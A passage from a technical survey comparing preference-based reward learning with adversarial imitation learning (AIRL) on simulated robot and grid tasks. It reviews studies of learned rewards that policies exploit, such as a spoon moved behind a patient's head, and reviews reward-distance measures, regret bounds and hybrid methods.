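A learned reward can predict held-out comparisons almost perfectly and still be unsafe to optimise, because those comparisons cover only behaviour like that in the dataset, while reinforcement learning searches for whatever behaviour has the highest learned return. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that optimising a reward necessarily shifts the distribution of behaviour, and that the reward may no longer be accurate after the shift.

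### Accurate rewards and failed policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this objection under conditions that favoured the learned reward. The tasks were Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target; Feeding, in which a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth; and Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers trained an expert on the true reward, replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, and compared every pair of the 324 resulting trajectories. All 52,326 comparisons were labelled correctly, and the reward network's inputs contained all the information needed to infer the true reward.

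They then trained one policy on the frozen learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each. In each pair of numbers below, the policy trained on the learned reward comes first. The results are averages over three runs:

| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success rate | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% / 83% | −42.7 / −5.6 | 45.0 / 3.4 |
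| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% / 99% | −27.4 / 128.9 | 277.2 / 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% / 97% | −47.2 / 248.4 | 16.6 / 10.3 |

The last column shows that the bad policy had a higher learned return than the good one in all three tasks. The learned reward was therefore wrong, and the bad behaviour was not caused by reinforcement learning failing to optimise it.

In the Feeding task, nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front. If three of them end with the spoon 20, 10 and 0 cm in front of the mouth, a reward for closeness to the mouth ranks them correctly. So does a reward equal to the spoon's signed position, which is −20, −10 and 0. But the signed-position reward gives a spoon 30 cm behind the mouth a score of +30, higher than the score for a spoon at the mouth. The learned reward had come to depend on signed position, and the policy trained on it moved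 the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

In Reacher, optimisation magnified a small error in the learned reward. Fast movement and high reward happened to be slightly correlated in the data, so the network learned a small bonus for the arm's speed, and the policy trained on that reward folded the arm and spun. Suppose the bonus is 0.01 times the speed. If speeds in the dataset differ by at most 10, the bonus changes the reward by at most 0.1 and rarely affects a comparison. But an arm spinning at a speed of 500 would gain 5 points per step, which could easily outweigh the penalty for being far from the target.

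Half-Cheetah was an exception. With the largest dataset, the learned reward ranked the expert well above the new policy, so the policy probably scored poorly because reinforcement learning failed. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs. T-REX's best robot results were also on Half-Cheetah, so they may be a poor guide to rewards with several parts.

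### What made the rewards worse

Irrelevant inputs were one cause of failure. Reacher's true reward does not depend directly on joint angles or angular velocities, and performance improved almost linearly as the researchers removed such inputs. This did not help in Feeding, where the learned reward depended in the wrong way on the spoon's position relative to the mouth, an input the true reward also uses.

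Rewards learned from labels with errors also produced far worse policies than rewards learned from perfect labels, even though the simulated judge, which followed the Bradley-Terry model, mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Test accuracy did not reveal the problem and was sometimes higher with the noisy labels. In theory, such errors can help identify a reward, but these experiments suggest that this benefit can be hard to obtain from a finite dataset.

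Tien and colleagues measured the learned rewards' distance from the true reward with EPIC, which removes differences due to shaping and scale. In Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels on the reward training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the data from policy training (0.164 against 0.130). A larger network showed the same reversal, so improving the fit to the comparisons can make a reward worse to optimise.

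Missing information had the largest effect. When the reward network could not observe what happened to the food, the policy trained on it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. With that information, the success rate was 97%. The success rate for Feeding in the main test was 60%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so a policy may not need information that its reward needs.

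Reward learning still failed on Itch Scratching with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no irrelevant inputs. A scratch requires contact, limited force and movement since the last contact, and the network did not learn to combine these conditions. Adding an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred improved performance greatly, but programming that input means specifying much of the reward by hand.

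### Training a new policy from scratch

In Tien and colleagues' main experiments, the dataset was fixed before policy training began. When people instead judge the policy's behaviour as it trains, they can correct the reward whenever the policy exploits an error. The resulting policy can perform well even if a new policy trained on the final reward would not.

McKinney and colleagues tested whether rewards learned from comparisons could train new policies on Half-Cheetah, using 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments labelled by a simulated judge. They varied how long the original policy trained while the comparisons were being collected, from 1 to 8 million steps. For each setting they learned ten rewards, froze them, and trained five new policies on each. Longer training improved the original policy but lowered the true return of the new ones.

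The number of comparisons was the same throughout, but the segments being compared differed. With 8 million steps, the original policy was already running well when it produced most of the segments, so the judge mainly compared good runs with other good runs. With 1 million steps, the segments covered the range from bad to good more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward overfits to good behaviour and gives poor guidance to a new policy, which performs badly at first. AIRL's final reward can fail for much the same reason.

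The effect did not appear in a 10 × 10 grid with a single goal, where longer training did not hurt new policies even though the learned rewards moved further from the true reward as measured by EPIC. The Half-Cheetah result comes from one robot with an almost linear reward, so it shows that concentrated data can be harmful but not how often this happens.

The mechanism is clearer in a larger grid, which has two rooms joined by a narrow doorway and rewards the agent for staying in the inside room. The original policy usually stayed there, so the dataset contained little about the outside room, and some networks gave arbitrary outside cells a higher reward than any inside cell. When new policies were trained on a single network's reward, some did much better than the original policy and almost as many did much worse, with some scoring close to zero.

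### Why a small error allows a large regret

The regret of a policy is its shortfall in true return compared with the best policy. Let J(π) be a policy's expected true return and Ĵ(π) its expected learned return. If π* is the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the learned reward, then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

This holds because Ĵ(π̂) is at least as large as Ĵ(π*). Each bracket is at most the total error in the reward along that policy's trajectories. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) uses a bound of this kind, in which the policy's visits determine how much each error counts.

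The average error on the comparison data, which does not appear in the inequality, limits the regret only if the data cover the states that the two policies visit. Suppose the learned reward is 10 too high in a state that makes up 0.1% of the data, and correct everywhere else. The average error on the data is 0.01. For a policy that spends all its time in that state, the average error is 10, and optimisation would favour that policy because of the overestimate.

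More comparisons do not necessarily make a learned reward safe to optimise. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the maximum-likelihood reward converges to the true one in the directions that the comparisons cover. Yet for any number of comparisons, there are problems where the policy that maximises this learned reward has an average regret of at least 0.1. The reward of an action that appears in few comparisons may be badly overestimated, and a policy that maximises the learned reward will then tend to choose that action.

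The proposed remedy is pessimism, which subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each policy's estimated value before choosing among them. If the data cover the best policy well enough, the regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

Pessimism can fail when the best action rarely appears in the data, as a counterexample in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) shows. Suppose a judge always prefers action 3 to action 2 and action 2 to action 1, but 99% of the comparisons are between 1 and 2. If the three fitted rewards must sum to zero and their squares to at most 2, the most likely values are about 0.97 for action 2 and 0.06 for action 3. Separating actions 1 and 2 takes up most of the range these constraints allow, so the fit ranks action 2 above action 3 even though every label is correct.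 Pessimism widens this error because it subtracts more from action 3, which appears less often.

Learning rewards from data other than comparisons also requires coverage. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) rely on it in *Pointwise or Pairwise* to derive regret bounds for learning both from numerical scores and from differences between scores. Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to maximum-entropy IRL, and the inequality above applies to any learned reward, including a frozen one from AIRL. The causal-confusion and retraining experiments did not test adversarial rewards, so although they are evidence against trusting preference-learned rewards, they are not evidence that adversarial rewards are safer.

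### Dividing credit among the steps

A comparison also provides little information about the rewards at individual steps. If a two-step segment should have a return of 1, its rewards could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 5 and −4. All three predict the same judgement but reward each action very differently. Overlapping segments and a shared network narrow the possibilities, but many remain with a few hundred labels on segments of 64 steps.

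*PAWS* avoids asking the model about single steps. It first fits an advantage function A to comparisons, using the regret model of preferences. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded segments, giving every step in a segment τ the same weight:

w(τ) = exp(A(τ)/λ)

Here A(τ) is the total advantage of the segment, and λ controls how selective the training is. Suppose four segments have advantages of 2, 1, 0 and −1. With λ = 1, their weights are 7.4, 2.7, 1 and 0.4, which is equivalent to learning from about 2.1 equally weighted segments. With λ = 10, the weights are nearly equal, and the equivalent number is 3.95. The user sets this number as a fraction of the data, and the algorithm finds the matching λ.

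On ten simulated manipulation tasks with 500 comparisons each, the two versions of PAWS succeeded about 78% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the best competing method and 57.3% for behavioural cloning. With 50 comparisons, the advantage over the best competitor almost disappeared (about 51% against 50.1%). On each of four locomotion robots, one of the two versions had the highest average return, but the paper's claim that both versions beat every other method is wrong for Half-Cheetah and Hopper.

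Two further experiments support the credit-assignment explanation. Weighting each step by its own learned advantage lowered the success rate from 78% to 67% with one network design and 63% with the other. The researchers also fitted the advantage function to 64-step segments but trained the policy on shorter ones, and the success rate fell steadily from 78.2% with 64 steps to 64.3% with 8. With labels from ten people, PAWS also did best on both tasks tested, with 57% against 55% for pressing a button and 86% against 77% for opening a door.

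The datasets suited this approach because each came from four policies of different skill, so a segment was usually good or bad throughout. When a segment mixes good and bad actions, PAWS gives both the same weight. PAWS only reweights recorded segments and never searches for new behaviour with a high predicted value. This protects it from the spinning arm but limits how far it can improve on the recordings. The advantage function it learns also depends on the training dynamics.

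### Learning without a separate reward model

Inverse preference learning removes the reward network but keeps a reward implicitly. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, train a Q-function and calculate the reward it implies:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

If Q = 5, the expected value of the next state is 4 and γ = 0.9, the implied reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. The algorithm adds up these implied rewards along each segment and adjusts Q until they fit the comparisons. Meanwhile, it updates V towards the value of the best policy. A penalty on large rewards fixes the constant that the comparisons leave undetermined. Without the penalty, the normalised score on one Hopper dataset fell from 73.6 to 10.4.

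On eight benchmark datasets with human labels, the method scored higher than a carefully tuned explicit reward on two and within 5% of it on four. Its results also varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 compared with 8.2. This makes it an attractive way to get a policy, but Hejna and Sadigh prove that, under suitable conditions, it converges to the policy that is optimal for the same regularised reward that an explicit network would fit. Dropping the network therefore adds no information about whether the patient wants the spoon at the mouth or behind it.

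*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) also drops the value functions. For a maximum-entropy expert, the optimal advantage equals α log π*(a|s), where α sets how random the expert is. Substituting this into the regret model turns the comparison loss into a loss on the policy, so the policy can be trained without reinforcement learning.

For comparisons between single actions with α = 1, if the policy gives the first action a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.2, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the first is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. Training adjusts the probabilities to match the judge's choices. Because the probabilities must sum to one, no undetermined constant remains.

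With limited data, the policy can also come to favour actions that nobody has judged. Suppose a third action in the example has the remaining probability of 0.2 and appears in no comparison. If the probabilities change to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the prediction is still 75% and the loss is the same, but the policy now usually takes the third action. Hejna and colleagues therefore add a conservative term that keeps the policy close to the data.

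With image inputs, contrastive preference learning matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. With denser comparisons, it beat those methods on five of six tasks. It did less well in the PAWS experiments, where it succeeded 67.6% of the time with 500 comparisons, against 59.8% for inverse preference learning. With 50 comparisons, both did slightly worse than behavioural cloning. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* criticises earlier methods for treating recorded trajectories as if an optimal policy had produced them, and instead models regret relative to the policy that generated them.

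Both approaches give up a directly learned reward that the user can transfer to another robot. With inverse preference learning, the user can calculate the implied reward from the finished Q-function but doesn't have to fit or check it separately. Contrastive learning produces only log π, the same dynamics-dependent quantity that AIRL learns before it separates out the reward.

### Possible repairs

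The standard remedy for these problems is to collect fresh comparisons as the policy trains. If the robot starts moving the spoon behind the patient's head, a judge can reject that behaviour and the reward will change. This worked well on Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, but it did not remove the confusion in Tien and colleagues' experiment. They ran 50 rounds, each time comparing ten new trajectories with one another and with the old ones, and the policies remained poor despite very low test error. They call this test preliminary, so it mainly shows that fresh comparisons are not guaranteed to work.

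The retraining experiments suggest that these labels should also keep covering bad behaviour. Otherwise the comparisons concentrate on whatever the current policy does well. Covering bad behaviour matters less to someone who needs a controller only for the original environment, because they can keep the policy and discard the reward.

Averaging five reward networks, each trained on a different resample of the comparisons, helped in the two-room grid, where every new policy did at least as well as the original one. If the networks' errors were independent, averaging would shrink them by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, which makes an isolated false peak less likely to exceed the real rewards. But errors that come from the data are not independent. Five networks trained on spoons approaching from the front could all learn the signed position. T-REX also averaged five networks and still scored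 zero on Hero.

Broader data address that problem directly. A few comparisons with the spoon behind the head would show that the signed position is wrong, but someone has to think to include them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights existing comparisons to correct for distribution shift in language models, but reweighting cannot supply information about behaviour that no comparison contains.

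Another option is to limit the optimisation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) found that optimising an imperfect reward often improves true performance up to a point and then reduces it, and derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline. Tien and colleagues instead penalised behaviour that a discriminator could distinguish from the reward's training data. The policies got worse, apparently because they exploited the discriminator's errors as well as the reward's. The discriminator was fixed before policy training, so the result may not apply to one that keeps learning, as AIRL's does.

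### Checking a reward before using it

On a benchmark, the direct approach is to compare the learned reward with the true one. But equivalent rewards can have very different values, and two tiny rewards with opposite signs have similar values but make opposite behaviour optimal. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues propose STARC, which first removes shaping and any redistribution of reward among possible next states, then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures the distance between them. They prove that this distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, and that EPIC gives neither.

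STARC needs the true reward, which a user with a new task does not have. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, propose a test that needs only comparisons and access to the environment:

1. Treat the preferred trajectories as an expert's and the rejected ones as a worse policy's.
2. Clone the worse policy, and estimate the expert's Q-function from the preferred trajectories.
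3. Move the cloned policy towards the expert in small steps, saving a series of policies along the way. With an exact Q-function, each is provably better than the last.
4. Run the saved policies, rank them by their return under the candidate reward, and calculate the rank correlation with the known order.

If the candidate reward swaps only the best two of five policies, the correlation is 0.9. A perfect match gives 1 and a reversed order gives −1.

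On Half-Cheetah, the new test gave 0.99 to both the true reward and a shaped version of it. Adding a small bonus for an unrelated goal lowered the score to 0.75, a large bonus lowered it to 0.52, and a random reward scored −0.93. An existing measure that checks only pairwise preferences gave a perfect score to every reward except the random one. The new test is therefore better at detecting a partly wrong reward, at least when the fault affects the order of these policies.

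It might still miss the failures that Tien and colleagues found. The saved policies all lie between the rejected behaviour and the expert's, and that range may not include an arm spinning at high speed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score validates a reward only for behaviour the trajectories cover. Their candidate rewards were also hand-made variants, not rewards learned from comparisons.

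Training a new policy on the frozen reward remains the more demanding check, because it searches for behaviour that the comparisons left out. It takes more compute, and a bad result can also come from the training algorithm. A person can separate these causes without knowing the true reward by comparing the new policy with the best behaviour seen so far. If the person prefers the older behaviour but the new policy has the higher learned return, the learned reward is wrong, and that comparison is worth adding to the dataset.

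## Both methods tested on the same tasks, alone and combined

Few researchers have run AIRL and preference learning on the same tasks. The two most useful comparisons come from a paper about a set of diagnostic tasks and another about a way of measuring reward quality. Neither paper proposes its own learning method, which removes one motive for bias in the comparisons.

### Small diagnostic tasks

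*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) uses simple tasks that each isolate one ability. It tested AIRL, GAIL, behavioural cloning and the preference method of Christiano and colleagues, running each 15 times per task, with 500,000 steps per run and no tuning. An optimal expert supplied the demonstrations, and the preference labels came from the true reward. AIRL received as many steps of expert demonstrations as it had training steps, so these tests don't show how well it works with few demonstrations.

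AIRL's results depended heavily on the code used. One implementation, with a state-action reward, scored well on most tasks and varied little between runs. On Parabola, where the agent moves sideways at a constant speed and must adjust its height to follow a curve, this implementation came close to the expert, while another did worse than random. A failed AIRL baseline is therefore weak evidence against the method unless someone has checked the code on a task it should solve.

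Preference learning scored reasonably well on average, but its runs varied widely. Some matched the expert, while others did little better than random. Its state-only version had the best score of any imitation or reward-learning method on Sort, where the agent puts four numbers in order by swapping them.

The preference-based method was unreliable on two tasks where the agent could end the episode early. Every step in these tasks has the same reward, and the implementation compared segments of equal length, so every comparison was a tie. The reward network therefore kept its random starting values, and a run succeeded only if those values happened to reward the right behaviour. These failures came from the constant that the Bradley-Terry model leaves undetermined in the reward.

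### Starting where the expert never went

Preference learning was the only method that solved InitShift, a small tree of choices. From the root, action 0 goes left and action 1 goes right. A second choice leads to one of four endpoints, with rewards of +1, −1, −1 and +2 from left to right. The expert starts at the root and takes action 1 twice to collect the +2. The learner starts on the left branch with one choice remaining, where action 0 gives +1 and action 1 gives −1.

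The demonstrations contain only action 1, so a reward that depends on actions tends to favour action 1. The learner then collects −1, while choosing at random averages 0. A state-only reward avoids this mistake, but the expert never visited either of the endpoints the learner can reach, so the demonstrations give no reason to prefer either. The state-only methods scored close to random, and more demonstrations from the root would not have helped.

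With comparisons, the learner tries both actions and the judge prefers the attempt that earned +1. This result depends more on where the data came from than on how each method fits a reward, since one demonstration from the learner's own starting place would also have solved the task. But an expert can give that demonstration only if they can perform the task from that place, whereas a judge sees the learner's attempts wherever it starts.

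*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves this advantage more generally, for rewards that are weighted sums of features. An optimal demonstration shows only that one trajectory is at least as good as the others from the same starting state, whereas a comparison can rank any two trajectories. A full set of comparisons therefore leaves less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations do. However, a full set for 1,000 trajectories contains 499,500 pairs. If only a few hundred pairs are labeled, a demonstration may rule out more rewards, because it ranks one trajectory against all the alternatives from its starting state.

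### Finding the goal before anyone can judge it

Preference learning struggled on Branching, where the agent must choose correctly between two actions ten times in a row. Any mistake leads to a dead end with no reward. Demonstrations show the whole path, so the methods that used them tended to do well.

Without demonstrations, a random policy finds the goal in one episode out of 1,024, or about 49 times in 50,000 episodes (500,000 steps). The learner gets no information about the path from comparing two failed attempts, because they tie. Freire and colleagues note that the learner has to find the goal several times before its reward changes much.

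They also describe how preference learning can get stuck after the policy finds a good state. If the policy reaches an unfamiliar state with a high true reward, the network's reward prediction for it is more or less arbitrary, and probably lower than its prediction for a fairly good state it has seen many times. Training then steers the policy away from the new state, so the state stops appearing in the comparisons that could have corrected the prediction.

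The most reliable fix was to take a random action 10% of the time when collecting trajectories to compare. This roughly matched or beat the original method on every task, and scored higher on Branching. A bonus for visiting states that had rarely appeared in comparisons also helped on Branching, but it did poorly on two tasks with large state spaces, apparently because the agent explored too much.

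The LargestSum task tested high-dimensional input directly. The agent sees 50 random numbers and has to say which half has the larger sum. Most methods fell short of the expert, but behavioural cloning matched it. Each episode lasts one step, so cloning becomes ordinary classification, with no later steps in which errors could compound. Learning a reward can evidently make an easy high-dimensional problem harder, but we can't infer much about Humanoid from this result because the task is so unlike walking.

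### How far the learned rewards are from the true one

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, compared the rewards themselves. They introduced EPIC, the distance that Tien and colleagues later used to study causal confusion. EPIC first converts each reward into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

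S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently at random. The formula removes shaping. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards 0.71 and opposite rewards 1.

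Gleave and colleagues tested learned rewards in the point maze that Fu and colleagues had used in 2017, where the opening in the wall changes sides for the transfer test. In the table, the distances use a mixture of random and expert behaviour. The other columns give true returns, which for new policies are averages over nine runs:

| Reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained alongside | New policy, same maze | New policy, changed maze |
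|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.057 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.404 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.894 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

A distance of 0.404 corresponds to a correlation of 0.67, and a distance of 0.894 to a correlation of −0.60. Once shaping was removed, the state-action reward therefore tended to be higher where the true reward was lower. Both AIRL policies had imitated the expert well during reward learning, but new policies trained on the frozen rewards failed even in the original maze. The reward learned from comparisons worked in both mazes.

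This is the clearest direct evidence that preference learning can produce the more reusable reward. It conflicts with the 2017 results, in which a policy trained on a state-only AIRL reward solved the changed maze. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm may explain some of the difference. Gleave and colleagues trained the new policies with PPO, which Zhang and colleagues later found less effective than SAC on AIRL's rewards in the harder transfers. But PPO worked well with both the true reward and the one learned from comparisons, so AIRL's rewards were at least harder to optimise.

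The data also favoured preference learning. Preference learning used 5 million steps in five-step segments, enough for about 500,000 comparisons, all labelled using the true reward. Christiano and colleagues' contractors would need more than 400 hours to label that many. The segments came from a chosen distribution of behaviour, so the learner didn't have to find the goal itself. Gleave and colleagues also tuned the preference method's settings but left AIRL's mostly at their defaults. In AIRL's favour, they gave it 100,000 expert steps and kept the best of five runs.

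*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes the standard form of EPIC for evaluating learned rewards outside their training data, where they can be inaccurate. In the maze, for example, EPIC includes the reward for jumping straight from one side of the wall to the other. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also warns that learned rewards for impossible transitions are often arbitrary. This problem affects state-only AIRL less, because its reward doesn't depend on the next state.

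Another problem is that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee low regret. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret that shrinks with the distance, while Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no such limit. The two results are compatible because the first limit is proportional to the overall size of the reward. Suppose two rewards favour opposite behaviour but share a huge term that affects no policy's return. Their correlation can be close to 1 and their distance close to 0. The limit is still correct, but the huge term makes it too loose to be useful.

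The measured distance from the true reward also depends on which transitions are sampled. Gleave and colleagues built a reward identical to the true one except for a false goal on the far side of the wall. On data from a random policy, its distance was 0.017, smaller than the 0.069 for the reward learned from comparisons, but a policy trained on the false-goal reward scored −30.4. On the mixture of random and expert data, its distance rose to 0.397.

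None of this changes the ranking in the table. The reward learned from comparisons was closer to the true reward than either AIRL reward on all three samples of behaviour, and also by two other distance measures. The new policies' scores, which don't depend on EPIC, also support the ranking.

### Six kinds of feedback on the same robots

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, 2025) compared learning from demonstrations with learning from comparisons on larger control tasks, including Humanoid. They also tested numerical ratings, corrections of the agent's behaviour, scores for groups of similar states and actions ("descriptions"), and comparisons between such groups. For each of ten environments, they simulated 10,000 pieces of feedback of each type, fitted a reward, and then trained new policies with that reward held fixed.

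Their experiment did not include an adversarial method. They treated each demonstration as preferable to a segment of random behaviour and fitted the reward with the Bradley-Terry loss. They also reset the simulator to states that weaker policies had reached and let the expert continue from there, which avoids the problem in InitShift. The results are therefore about the information in demonstrations, which AIRL might use better or worse than their method did.

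Of the feedback types, descriptions generally led to the highest scores, but demonstrations did best on Swimmer, a simulated robot that moves through a fluid. Across the environments, other types often matched or beat comparisons. On Ant and Swimmer, the learned rewards generally led to much worse policies than the true reward did.

A learned reward's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted the policy's score. Learned rewards on Ant correlated strongly with the true one but produced mediocre policies, while rewards learned from demonstrations on Humanoid correlated weakly but produced nearly expert scores. Metz and colleagues conclude that quite different rewards can be effective. That may be right, but the correlation they describe lacks EPIC's correction for shaping, so a shaped version of the true reward could also correlate weakly with it. The Humanoid result is also less impressive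 than it sounds, because standing still earns most of their experts' scores of about 5,400 to 6,300.

Adding noise lowered the quality of rewards learned from comparisons and ratings more than that of rewards learned from demonstrations. But the researchers simulated bad demonstrations by adding random numbers to the recorded states and actions, so the result may not hold for demonstrators who make consistent mistakes.

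Metz and colleagues also averaged the rewards from all six feedback types. The average matched the best single type on Half-Cheetah but was no better than a typical one on Walker2d. In preliminary tests on Half-Cheetah, mixtures generally did better when they left out corrections, the worst feedback type on that task. Combining feedback types can therefore add errors as well as information, and the results depend heavily on how a method combines them.

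### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Branching and InitShift suggest why it might help to use both kinds of data. Demonstrations can lead the learner to a goal it would not find by itself, and comparisons can correct the learner in places the expert never visited.

The simplest way to combine demonstrations and comparisons is in sequence. Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used demonstrations to roughly estimate which rewards were plausible, then asked people for comparisons to refine the estimate. In numerical experiments, this was significantly more efficient than learning from comparisons alone. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* first trained the policy to imitate an expert, so that early clips would show behavior worth judging. It then trained a reward model on both comparisons and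 demonstrations.

Training on demonstrations first and preferences second can also lose information. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* warns that the learner may forget information found only in the demonstrations, or never use it if the policy explores too little during the demonstration stage. Several newer methods therefore use both kinds of data throughout training.

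### Putting both into one discriminator

*Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (2023) adds preference comparisons to adversarial training. Its method, AILP, can't simply require the discriminator to score preferred behaviour higher, because those scores depend on the current policy and a judge's preferences don't.

Suppose an expert chooses action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time, and a judge prefers A. The current policy chooses A 90% of the time. An ideal discriminator assigns log-odds of log(0.8/0.9) = −0.12 to A and log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 to B. This is correct for imitation, because the policy should choose B more often. But a preference loss applied to these log-odds would push the discriminator to score A above B, so the two losses would conflict.

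AILP solves this by adding the logarithm of the policy's own probability before comparing trajectories. The scores become log 0.8 = −0.22 for A and log 0.2 = −1.61 for B, which agree with the judge no matter how the policy changes. AILP leaves this term out when training the policy, because it tended to dominate the reward and made SAC's value estimates unreliable.

AILP also replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a hinge loss, which penalises the discriminator only if it ranks a pair in the wrong order. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps pushing the two returns apart even after the order is right, which made training less stable.

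*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that the two losses may still give conflicting signals. Conflict seems likely when the demonstrations are poor, because one loss rewards copying the demonstrator while the other may favour better behaviour. Even with a perfect expert, the corrected score is only log π, which may not transfer if the robot changes.

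### Using comparisons to choose what to imitate

*Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Cao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced preference-aided imitation learning (PAIL), which keeps the two losses separate. PAIL starts with an unlabelled mixture of good and bad demonstrations, collects a small number of comparisons between segments of them, and fits a reward to these comparisons. It uses the reward to choose which demonstrations to imitate. It does not train the policy directly on the reward, because a reward fitted to so few comparisons could mislead the policy.

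The weight of each demonstration is proportional to exp(return/β), where the return comes from the learned reward and β controls how selective the method is. If three demonstrations have learned returns of 3, 2 and 0, their weights are 71%, 26% and 4% with β = 1, and 38%, 34% and 28% with β = 10. A discriminator then compares the policy with the reweighted demonstrations in the usual adversarial way.

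PAIL regularly adds the policy's recent trajectories to the demonstrations, favouring those with high learned returns, so that the policy can surpass the original demonstrations. It then collects more comparisons, choosing pairs for which several reward networks give different predictions. An error in the learned reward can still add bad trajectories to the set, but the policy only imitates behaviour that has occurred, so it has less opportunity to exploit unrealistically high reward predictions.

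The method has a bound on how much worse the learned policy can be than the best demonstrator. One part of the bound grows with the number of poor demonstrations and shrinks as the learned reward separates them from the good ones. For γ = 0.99, true rewards between 0 and 1, and ten poor demonstrations, this part is 4,000 × exp(−gap/β), where the gap is the difference in learned return between the top-scoring good demonstration and the top-scoring poor one. No policy's return can exceed 100 under these conditions, so the bound is uninformative until the gap exceeds about 3.7β. A smaller β reduces this part but increases another, which penalises unequal weights among the good demonstrations.

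Cao and colleagues tested PAIL on eight simulated locomotion tasks and a grid world. With few comparisons, it beat the baselines on every locomotion task, by 73.2% on average. With plenty of comparisons, it was still best on most tasks. This suggests that even imperfect demonstrations are especially valuable when labels are scarce. (The average percentage is harder to interpret, because a baseline with a very low score can make the improvement look enormous.)

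### Ranking demonstrations above the policy's attempts

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* provides the most complete test of each source alone and together. Its method, LEOPARD, turns everything into rankings. Each comparison ranks one segment above another, and each demonstration ranks above every trajectory the policy has produced so far. The probability that a demonstration wins is

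exp(G_demo) / (exp(G_demo) + Σ exp(G_policy))

where the sum covers the policy's trajectories. If a demonstration has a learned return of 3 and three attempts by the policy have returns of 1, 1 and 0, this probability is 76%. Training the reward raises it. If someone has also ranked the demonstrations, LEOPARD uses that ranking too.

Ranking demonstrations above the policy's trajectories compares the expert with the policy, as AIRL does, but without a discriminator term that changes with the policy's probabilities. LEOPARD also keeps all the policy's old trajectories, so the reward must still score early failures below the demonstrations. However, the ranking becomes wrong if the policy outperforms the demonstrator.

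The researchers simulated all the feedback and ran each experiment 16 times. To keep the comparison fair, the combination used half as many comparisons and half as many demonstrations as the experiments with one source. The table gives the average true return at the end of training:

| Feedback | Half-Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
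| Demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Half of each | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |

Demonstrations alone did at least as well as comparisons alone on every task. The difference was negligible on Half-Cheetah but large on Ant. Comparisons failed completely on Cliff Walking, a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every step it spends away from the goal, and an episode lasts 250 steps, so a score of −252 suggests that the policy learned to avoid the cliff but almost never reached the goal. This resembles the failure on Branching. Replacing half of the comparisons with demonstrations solved Cliff Walking.

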